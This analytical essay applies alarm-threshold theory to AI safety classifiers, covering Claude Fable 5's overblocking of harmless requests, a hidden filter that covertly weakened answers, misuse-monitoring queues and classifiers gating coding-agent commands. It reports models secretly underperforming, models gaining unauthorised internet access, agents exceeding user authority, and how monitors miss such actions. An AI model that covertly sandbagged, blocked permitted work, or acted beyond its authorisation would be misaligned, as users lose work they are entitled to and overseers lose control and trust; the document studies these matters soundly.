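Adding the probability helped much more. Without advice, people's decisions had an average expected cost of $1,084 a night, compared with $920 for the best possible policy. Advice at the correct threshold of 20% reduced the cost to $1,050, about a fifth of the possible improvement. Advice that included the probability reduced it to $991, more than half. The experiment is a weak test of whether false alarms matter, because all four ratios were between 53% and 68%, but it suggests that small adjustments to a threshold accomplish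 little.

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok used a forecasting game to compare probabilities with advice alone. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The probability of a loss changed from round to round and averaged 50%. For half the students, protection cost 75 tokens, so they did best to pay only when the probability was above 75%. The table shows how often these students made the better choice.

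| Forecast | When paying was better | When taking the risk was better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 77% |
| Advice only | 62% | 86% |
| Probability only | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Without a forecast, most students took the risk. Advice to keep doing so worked well, but they ignored 38% of the recommendations to pay, even though the probability of a loss was always above 75% when they were advised to pay. When protection cost 25 tokens, the pattern reversed. Most students paid by default, and probabilities were better than advice at persuading them to take a risk.

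False alarms account for part of the gap. The more wrong forecasts students had seen, the less likely they were to depart from their usual choice when a forecast called for it. This happened with every kind of forecast, but more so with advice alone. Bolton and Katok suggest that people lose confidence when they observe more uncertainty than a forecaster has admitted. In a second study, they explained to some students how the advice followed from the costs and probabilities, but found little evidence that this could replace giving the probability.

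Both experiments used common events, and LeClerc found that giving people probabilities can worsen their decisions when an event is rare. In another salting experiment, 286 students faced one night when the temperature might fall to 0°F or below. Special treatment cost $2,000 and prevented a loss of $12,000, so it was worth buying if the probability was at least 17%. Among students who saw only a temperature forecast, 83% bought the treatment when the probability was 31%, compared with 29% of those who also saw the probability.

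A third group learned how the odds compared with those of a typical winter night. When the probability was 31%, the odds were 13.5 times higher than usual, and 91% of this group bought the treatment. But 41% of this group also bought it when the probability was 10%, which was too low to justify the cost, compared with 15% of the students who saw the probability. Each of these percentages comes from about two dozen people who each made one decision.

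People may treat a 1% probability as zero, even though a rare hazard may deserve a response at that level. An agency could state the probability along with a recommendation and the size of the possible loss, but neither experiment tested that combination for a rare disaster.

### A second test

Another way to use more evidence is to run a second test on the cases that set off the first alarm, and to act only if both are positive. Suppose each test has a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%, their errors are independent, and one case in 1,000 is a hazard. The first alarm multiplies the odds of a hazard by 99, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 9%. The second multiplies the odds by 99 again, which raises the probability to 91%. Together the tests catch 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%, of the hazards.

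Making the first test's threshold stricter, instead of adding a second test, would lose more hits. Under the bell-curve model, cutting the first test's false alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 gives a similar PPV, 89%, but reduces the hit rate to 82%. The second test loses so few hits because it adds new evidence.

The benefit depends heavily on independence. The table shows a million cases, 1,000 of them hazards, under different assumptions about the second test.

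| Stage | Cases tested | Hits | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 1,000,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Second test, independent errors | 10,980 | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Second test, a tenth of the first false alarms always fool it | 10,980 | 980 | 1,090 | 47% |
| Second test, same errors as the first | 10,980 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |

If even one false alarm in ten has a cause that also triggers the second test, most of the remaining alarms are false. If the tests make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. Most of the false conflict alerts in West African airspace arose because the system displayed one aircraft as two. A second program reading the same display data would have confirmed these conflicts, but a controller comparing the radar track with the aircraft's own position report might have noticed the error. A designer should therefore choose a second test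 that uses a different sensor or method, even if it is somewhat less accurate than a copy of the first.

Because the second test examines only about 1% of the cases, it could cost 100 times as much per case as the first and only about double the total bill. Staff may still not have time for the checks. If each took five minutes, the 10,980 checks would take 915 hours, or nearly an hour for each hazard found. Manzey and colleagues found that people seldom ignored alarms they could check, but the checks took time from their other work. In a tornado or an imminent collision, there may be no time to check.

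In the example, requiring two positive results also adds about ten misses per million cases but avoids about 9,900 unnecessary responses. At a C/L of 0.01, the second test is worthwhile if it costs less than about 81% of a full response. If the loss from a miss is more than 1,000 times the cost of responding, the second test does harm even if it is free. A negative second result lowers the probability of a hazard from 9% to 0.1%, which still justifies a response when the loss is that large.

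A designer who is mainly worried about misses could instead act when either test is positive. If both tests ran on every case, they would catch 99.99% of hazards but produce nearly twice as many false alarms as one test alone.

### Persuading people to respond

In 1995, Bliss, Dunn and Fuller used two methods to get people to answer a larger share of alarms, and neither changed the detector. One was to tell people that the alarm was more reliable than it was, and the other was to make the alarm more urgent. Both methods counter the cry-wolf effect directly, but neither gives people better evidence about which alarms are true.

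Overstating an alarm's reliability will probably have less effect as people gain experience with the alarm. Suppose someone is 95% sure that an alarm is right 90% of the time, as its maker says, and the only alternative is that it is right 25% of the time. If three of the first four alarms are false, then by Bayes' rule their confidence in the maker's figure should fall from 95% to about 14%.

People seem to learn roughly how reliable an alarm is. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey asked the users of the chemical-plant alarm to estimate its reliability after 100 practice containers. The estimates rose almost in line with the true PPV, though people overestimated the lowest value and underestimated the two highest. The estimates also predicted how many alarms people later answered.

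Those people heard a buzzer after every wrong decision. Someone who hears a siren twice a year, and seldom finds out whether it was justified, might believe an exaggerated claim for much longer. When they learn that it was exaggerated, they have reason to doubt the agency's honest claims too. The exaggeration also leads people to take precautions that cost more than they are worth whenever the true PPV is below their C/L.

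Making an alarm more urgent may have a longer-lasting effect if people were failing to notice it, since a louder or stranger sound is harder to overlook. It helps less if people noticed the alarm but did not believe it. In Bliss's dissertation, described earlier, urgency changed response rates only modestly. If every alarm is urgent, people cannot use urgency to pick out the most serious ones, and they may get used to the new sound as they did to the old one. An urgent signal can keep its meaning if the system reserves it for the most probable or most dangerous cases, as one level of a graded alarm.

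### Better detectors and explanations

A better detector reduces both false alarms and misses. In the example with a d' of 3, the best threshold gave 11,600 false alarms and 233 misses. If engineers raised d' to 4 and moved the threshold to its new best position of 2.58, there would be about 5,000 false alarms and 78 misses. The total cost would fall by 62%, from 35,600 units to 13,600. But 84% of the alarms would still be false, so operators might still respond poorly. For a very rare hazard, a better detector may need to be combined with a graded alarm or a second test.

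Engineers can sometimes find large improvements by sorting past false alarms by cause. In the West African records, one kind of fault produced 258 of the 313 false alerts. Repairing it would barely change the false alarm ratio, because only two alerts were true, but it would spare controllers four out of five interruptions without adding a miss.

The evidence on explaining a false alarm afterwards is mixed. LeClerc cites a 2001 study by Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin that linked tolerance of false alarms to the ability to recognise their cause. In Breznitz's experiments, however, an explanation did not restore the credibility of a cancelled threat.

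The content of the explanation probably matters. "The sensor was faulty and we have replaced it" gives people a reason to disregard the false alarm when they judge the next alarm, but if the sensor hasn't been repaired or replaced, they have good reason to expect another false alarm. "The storm had a 30% chance of reaching us and turned away" shows that the warning was reasonable, especially if the forecaster gave the 30% beforehand.

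## Thresholds for AI classifiers that block requests automatically

Companies that offer AI chatbots run harm classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests for signs of dangerous use, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. When a classifier flags a request, the software blocks it or passes it to a less capable model. The software responds to every alarm without a person having to believe it, so the classic cry-wolf effect cannot occur at this step, even if nearly every alarm is false.

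The cost-loss rule for an operator who obeys every alarm therefore fits these systems well. But the senders of blocked requests usually meant no harm, and false alarms can change what they do next.

### From a score to a block

A harm classifier typically scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the software acts if the score exceeds a threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company trains such a classifier. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to block or allow, and use it to develop training examples. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifier reviews the user's latest message as well as files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that the user did not type can set it off.

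Anthropic handles flagged requests differently depending on the product, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the company's own apps, a flagged request falls back to a less capable model, Claude Opus, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

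Sending blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them reduces the cost of false alarms. Suppose a harmless user values an answer from the best model at $1 more than a refusal, but at only $0.20 more than an answer from the weaker model. A false alarm then costs the user $0.20 instead of $1. If the weaker model would give a malicious user little help, blocking still prevents nearly the same loss, so C/L also falls to about a fifth, which justifies a lower threshold.

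### Claude Fable 5 from launch to pause

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had previously given models of this class only to selected organisations, because the models were skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival, and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers cautiously and expected them to flag some harmless requests. It reported that they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Blocking was far broader in biology, where Anthropic later wrote that it had intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked".

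Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the "safety margin" behind these settings. The company deliberately makes its classifiers fire on requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. In the language of signal detection, this is a low threshold. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a later post, Anthropic set out what this means for cybersecurity:

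| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow, with some false alarms |

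Complaints began within a day. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that customers were having harmless questions refused. Examples in Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026) include a one-word greeting, an immunologist's use of the word "cancer" and edits to a CV that contained the job title "Application Security Architect".

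The strongest criticism was of a different filter, which Anthropic had disclosed in the system card but not in the launch announcement. When this filter detected work on building the most advanced language models, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called this "secret sabotage" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

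Anthropic apologised and made the filter visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement that the hidden version could be narrower and have "very few false positives". People can probe a visible filter for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust. Making the filter visible therefore risked more false alarms, and the company told Goldman that users might see more of them while it refined the classifiers.

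On June 12 the US government put export controls on the model, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with an improved classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

On August 7, Anthropic announced a revised biology classifier that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe exempt harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, so Anthropic did not consider the model usable for professional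 biology research or drug development.

Anthropic also began to charge for some blocked requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists three categories in which a customer pays even if the block comes before any output: biology, the development of advanced language models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic intends the charge to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass the safeguards. It chose these categories because it measured "low volumes of false positives" in them as of September 2026. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output remain free.

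A category with few blocks will have few false positives even if most of its blocks are false, so a low volume of false positives does not show that the charge usually falls on the right people. A customer would want to know the false alarm ratio, which is the share of blocks that are false. Anthropic's help page instead describes these as the categories with the lowest false positive *rates*, which differ from both the volume and the ratio.

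On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In June it had instead accepted a very low threshold so that it could release a model early.

### What the launch figures count

Published figures for how often Fable 5's filters fired range from 0.03% to nearly 100%, mostly because they measure different things. The figures from outside testers come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

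| Figure | Share of what | Measured or estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.03% | All traffic, for the hidden filter only | Anthropic |
| Under 5% | Sessions in which a visible filter fired | Anthropic |
| About 8% | Tasks in a general test of useful work | Artificial Analysis |
| About 35% | Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | The test's evaluators |
| Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI |

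Noqta gives a figure of 0.05% for the hidden filter and cites Fortune, but Goldman's article in Fortune has 0.03%, as does the original system card quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026). The 0.05% is therefore probably a misquotation of the 0.03%. Neither figure covers the visible filters that blocked greetings and biology questions. The best launch figure for those filters is Anthropic's "less than 5% of sessions".

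The share of sessions in which a classifier fires can be far higher than the share of requests, because the classifiers check every request and a session may contain many. If a filter fired at random on 0.05% of requests, it would fire at least once in 4.9% of sessions with 100 requests and in 39% of sessions with 1,000. Sessions are the better unit for measuring lost use in Anthropic's apps, because after a fallback the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. One false alarm can therefore affect the rest of the conversation.

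The figures in the table include correct blocks as well as false ones, so none of them is a false alarm rate. Which blocks are false depends on the definition of the hazard. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier fires on content outside the scope the company has set. By that definition, blocking a student's question about virology is correct. If the hazard is a person who intends harm, the same block is a false alarm, and so are nearly all the others, because such people are rare.

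### Damage without an operator

The best-documented harm is lost use of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores that Vals AI gave Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, Fable 5 scored 93% and came second. When blocked questions counted as failures, it scored 56% and came 94th. A fallback model can therefore recover much of the loss, but it recovers less on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% for those that the filters diverted, although the diverted tasks may also have been harder. These tests contain much more science than ordinary conversations, so they overstate the loss for a typical user but may describe it fairly well for a scientist.

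Individual cases show that some users leave, but not how many. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to waiting several days, showing identity documents and giving up protections against data retention. He instead fixed the flaw with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

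Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes two exemption schemes that the company runs, one for cybersecurity work with a defensive purpose and one for organisations that do life-science research. These schemes can reduce false alarms without moving the threshold, because they add evidence that the request does not contain. Anthropic notes that legitimate and harmful versions of a high-risk cybersecurity task differ in who is doing the work and whether they are authorised to do it. Checking the user's identity is like adding a second test that uses a different sensor. The schemes work less well if honest users don't apply because they find the check too burdensome.

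A hidden filter can discourage people from using a model even for requests it would never block. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes asking friends in AI safety research whether the filter would affect their work. Almost none could tell, and they were very hesitant to use the model. Users also cannot report false alarms they cannot see, so the developer loses a source of corrections. By contrast, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible filters frustrating but accepts that Anthropic was consistent in using them.

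The idea that false alarms push developers to loosen their filters is mostly inference. The August revision followed two months of complaints, but Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives, so it might have made the same change anyway. Complaints about the hidden filter clearly did change the company's policy within days, but they made the filter visible rather than looser. Pressure can also make filters stricter, as the government's intervention did in June with the cybersecurity filter. Still, a developer hears about false alarms every day from paying customers, whereas a miss may go unnoticed until it causes harm, and that difference probably affects where developers set their thresholds.

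### How wide a margin can the harm justify?

The cost-loss rule can justify blocking almost every request in a field if a miss could be catastrophic. The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows, even roughly, the loss from answering one harmful request.

An invented example shows how much depends on this number. Suppose that one biology request in a million is harmful and that each false alarm costs the user $1. The wide margin blocks 90% of harmless requests, and the narrow margin blocks 85% fewer of them, or 13.5%. The table applies the bell-curve model to a poor detector and a better one. The last column gives the loss per harmful request at which each margin would be best.

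| Detector | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Loss that justifies this margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| d' of 1.5 | 90% | 0.3% | $21 million |
| d' of 1.5 | 13.5% | 35% | $0.6 million |
| d' of 3 | 90% | 0.001% | $4.2 billion |
| d' of 3 | 13.5% | 3% | $3.3 million |

If a pandemic caused $10 trillion of damage, a loss of $21 million per request would mean that answering one harmful request raised the chance of such a pandemic by about 1 in 500,000, while a loss of $4.2 billion would mean about 1 in 2,400. The first figure is more plausible, since most harmful requests would probably come to nothing. The wide margin is therefore much easier to defend while the detector is poor, and a developer should narrow it as the detector improves.

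Anthropic's own argument has this form. Anthropic points out that legitimate biology can closely resemble dangerous biology. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The company could not separate such cases well at launch, and it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. According to its system card, the underlying model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, even for the many people who never ask about biology.

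Biologists lost little from a false alarm compared with that delay, because they still had the model they would otherwise have used. But they lost the new model's advantage on nearly every question compared with what a narrower filter would have allowed. The comparison with delay therefore supports releasing the model with a wide margin, but does not show that the margin was the right width.

The rule also explains why the same company uses different filters for different models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 has no fallback for biology because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is more capable, and its biology filter is similar to Fable 5's. A stronger model could do more harm by answering the same question from the same sender, so a smaller probability of harm is enough to justify a block.

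Critics have two objections to the values of C and L. One is that false alarms do more harm than annoying users. If a filter stops an engineer from fixing a flaw in a product, attackers can still exploit it, so the false alarm itself adds to the danger. In biology, false alarms slow medical research. Anthropic itself believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine, so it is hard to treat these false alarms as minor.

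The other objection is that blocks prevent less harm than they seem to. techtipsy argues that criminals use models without safeguards. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a block prevents almost no harm, so L is close to zero. Anthropic accepts this for software flaws that other widely available models can find, and it wants Fable 5 to be able to find and fix them. But it blocks a large fraction of requests to do so, as a safety margin around more dangerous requests.

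This second objection is weaker for the most advanced abilities, which Anthropic says it most wants to withhold, because it fails where no other available model can give the same help. The critics' case is therefore strongest in everyday security work, where substitutes exist and blocking defenders is harmful, while Anthropic's is strongest in advanced biology, where the possible loss is largest and substitutes are fewest.

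### What happened to the misses

An 85% fall in fallbacks could come from a better classifier, a higher threshold or both. In the example with a d' of 1.5, getting that reduction by raising the threshold alone would increase misses from 0.3% to 35% of harmful requests. To get the same reduction and keep misses at 0.3%, the developer would have to raise d' to about 3.9.

Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving so that more requests get through, and the company also wrote that the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. It checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. But the announcement's text gives no hit rate for either version, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the miss rate changed.

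Anthropic has published more about hits in cybersecurity. In its launch announcement, the company reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests an outside partner sent it about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests. If there were 100, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), and if there were 1,000, about 0.3%. The later figure of more than 99% applies to a single technique that the company had trained the new classifier to block, so it doesn't measure the hit rate for harmful requests in general.

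The share of harmful requests that a classifier misses is hard to measure from ordinary traffic, because users may complain when a harmless request is blocked but will not report a harmful one that gets through. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new kinds of attack and partly to find false positives, and these records should help its staff find some misses later. A developer could also test the old and new classifiers on the same private set of harmful and harmless requests, then publish each classifier's false-positive and miss rates with the number of requests tested. That would show how much of an improvement came from a better detector without revealing which requests got through.

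## Thresholds for AI alerts that a person must act on

Many AI alerts go to a person instead of triggering an automatic block. Company staff read conversations that a classifier has flagged, security analysts check reports of suspicious logins, and programmers approve or refuse an AI agent's commands before they run. People can lose trust in these alerts, so the threshold has to account for the cry-wolf effect as well as the harm that errors cause.

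### A queue of flagged conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has its model Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and why. Claude also gives a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful and 94% of those it marks as high-priority, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

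Most flags would still be false if serious misuse is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is a high-priority case, a million conversations contain 100 such cases. Self-assessment would flag 94 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless conversations, for a PPV of 0.9%. If each review took five minutes, staff would spend about nine hours for each real case they found.

The priority score lets staff read the most suspicious conversations first. A second stage, where a slower, more careful classifier re-examines each flag, can also shorten the queue. The table gives estimates of both effects. The estimate for the priority score assumes bell curves of equal width. The estimate for the second stage uses the results of one that Anthropic built to check coding agents' commands. That stage removed 95% of false alarms and 11% of hits.

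| What staff read, per million conversations | Conversations | Real cases among them | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 10,093 | 94 | 0.9% |
| The top 1,080 or so by score | 1,080 | 79 | 7% |
| The top 156 or so by score | 156 | 56 | 36% |
| Flags that a second stage confirms | 554 | 84 | 15% |

Reading only the top of the list has the same effect as raising the threshold. With 156 reviews instead of 10,093, staff would miss 38 more real cases. The second stage finds more real cases for the same amount of reading, since the top 554 flags by score would contain only about 72. That advantage depends on the second stage not repeating the first stage's mistakes.

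Staff can also judge accounts instead of single conversations. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and passes accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. If false alarms occurred at random, an honest account with 100 conversations a day would collect ten or more flags on fewer than one day in a million, while an account with 20 harmful conversations would collect about 19. In practice false alarms are not random, because a fraud investigator or a crime novelist could set off the classifier every day. Grouping therefore removes isolated false alarms but not repeated ones.

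Self-assessment runs in the background and does not block anything. In tests that 凤凰网 describes, using it to block attackers live would have cut their success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a block shows an attacker which wording to change, while a silent alert does not. The drawback of silent alerts is delay, which matters little for a fraud that runs for weeks but a great deal for a single dangerous answer.

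### What the 94% measures

The published rates compare self-assessment with another classifier's output, not with whether each conversation was actually harmful. A harmful conversation that both miss counts as a correct rejection, and a harmless one that both flag counts as a hit.

This can matter a great deal when real cases are rare. Suppose that the stronger classifier catches all 100 real cases in a million conversations but also marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, about 1,000, as high-priority. In the worst case, self-assessment could match 94% of the classifier's 1,100 marks but catch only 34 of the real cases. It would probably catch more, because a detector that spots harmless lookalikes will usually spot real cases too. But shared blind spots are likely, because Anthropic trained self-assessment on examples written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. A sample of conversations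 that people had labelled independently would show how large the problem is.

The assumed base rate is uncertain too, and some of the events that AI companies look for are far rarer than 1 in 10,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, or about one known case in 120 million. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would have flagged 4.8 million harmless transcripts, and even a rate of one in a million would have produced 481 false alarms. One of the incidents happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

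A strict enough classifier can produce few enough alerts for people to read. Anthropic ran about 133 million exchanges with its biological-weapons filters off, then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent by a person. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Exempting the company's own staff would have cut the number of alerts by 63%, but the check would then have missed any attacker who got a job there. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have been hired at one of its vendors.

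### How reviewers might respond

The claim that reviewers will start to dismiss flags when 99% of them are false rests on analogy with other operators, not on measurements of people who review AI conversations. In the closest laboratory parallel, by Manzey and colleagues, students who could check each alarm checked nearly all of them even at a PPV of 0.1, until a third task made them busier. A reviewer's whole job is to check flags, so reviewers probably won't leave them unanswered as nurses do with alarms. A reviewer with a long queue is more likely to skim the conversation and close the case.

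Security analysts are a closer match because they too read alerts and decide which to escalate. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, cites the University of North Carolina Wilmington, where the monitoring system raises about 100 alarms a day and finds 2 to 4 actual incidents. Roden, who had worked as an analyst there, ran an experiment with 51 people to test how false alarms affect such decisions.

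Each participant judged 50 simulated alerts about "impossible travel", in which someone appears to log in from two cities too far apart for the time between logins. Some of these alerts have innocent causes, such as a phone that connects through its home country. Participants saw the type of internet provider, the number of failed logins and other clues, and then chose whether to escalate each one. The false alarm ratio was 50% for one group and 96% for the other, which saw only two true alerts.

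| | 50% of alerts false | 96% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts escalated | 84% | 98% |
| False alerts dismissed | 68% | 74% |
| Share of escalated alerts that were true | 75% | 17% |
| Average time for all alerts | 14.0 minutes | 19.3 minutes |

The group with more false alarms was slower but missed fewer true alerts, the opposite of what the cry-wolf effect predicts. Roden suggests that these participants learned what normal activity looked like and so noticed anything unusual.

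The result is weaker than it looks. Everyone received one alert that Roden had designed to be an obvious attack. It was one of only two true alerts in the 96% group but one of 25 in the 50% group, so the 50% group had a harder test. Roden also put an entire class of 20 students in the 50% group by mistake, and the volunteers from outside the classes, who worked more slowly, were mostly in the 96% group. The fall in the share of escalations that were correct needs no psychological explanation, because the change in base rate alone would have reduced it from 75% to about 10% even if both groups had made decisions equally well.

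There is also some doubt about how many of the second group's alerts were true. Roden and Layman (2020), in a paper also titled *Cry Wolf*, describe the same experiment but give that group seven true alerts and a false alarm ratio of 86%. If five true alerts were scored as false in the thesis, up to 48% of the group's escalations could have been correct instead of 17%. Its hit rate could also have been no better than the other group's, since it would have been 85% if participants escalated four of those five alerts on average.

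People did not stop escalating alerts when most were false, but they had to decide on every alert, had no other work, and finished within an hour, so they had little opportunity to ignore any. Most participants were students with no security experience. Sawyer's earlier experiment on malicious emails, which Roden cites, had a different result: accuracy was lowest when attacks were rarest.

### Approving an agent's commands

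Alerts to programmers who use AI agents are easier to measure. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped paying attention. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 3% of prompts but 39% of the plans Claude proposes for a task. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this comparison does not show how well they look for danger.

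Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about permission prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

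The cry-wolf effect could explain this decline, because someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another. Habituation and tiredness could also explain it, and the experiment cannot separate the three causes. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so a programmer protecting a company's database might do better.

People probably don't miss dangerous commands mainly because they can't recognise them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed about a third of the threats overall but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. They knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, missed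 86% of the commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. The people and the commands differed between the two cases, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is what we would see if people looked much harder when they expected to find threats.

Expecting threats led players to block safe commands by mistake. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

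Many users have chosen to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts.

### Replacing the person with a second classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for most of its individual and team plans. A classifier checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous or unauthorised, and Claude then looks for another way to do the task. In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped 6 that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have raised the hit rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had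 to answer every permission prompt.

The classifier's quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and its second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
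| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With so few real cases, the true miss rate for both stages could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 780 false alarms for each extra miss. Anthropic notes that a false alarm usually leads to a single retry, and losing a production database could easily be more than 780 times as bad as that. By this calculation, the first stage alone might look better.

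But the calculation doesn't account for how users behave. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. At the lower threshold, with a false alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach twenty false blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at the higher threshold, where the rate is 0.4%. The lower threshold would soon bring back the prompts that people approve without reading. A somewhat higher threshold can therefore make the whole system safer, even though the classifier misses more of the actions it should block.

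How many dangerous actions the classifier catches depends heavily on the test:

| Dangerous actions | Number | Share that auto mode caught |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 94% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 89% |
| Real cases of Claude exceeding its authority | 52 | 83% |
| Actions after deliberately ambiguous requests | 142 | 19% |

The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent evaluation using requests that left a task's scope or risk unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review* gives the underlying counts. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 dangerous actions and blocked 20% of the harmless ones. The rates imply that 51 of the misses never reached the classifier. Auto mode does not check edits to files inside the user's project, which the evaluation identifies as a major cause of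 the high miss rate.

The test was deliberately harder than normal use, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Still, the test shows where automatic approval is weakest. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Only the user knows what they meant, so a prompt adds the most information in these cases. The 13.6% figure for human testers comes from clearly dangerous commands, so it does not show how well people judge ambiguous ones.

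For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. If the laboratory findings carry over, that review will work better when automatic approval removes most routine prompts, because the rest will be more likely to matter.

### When to tell the police

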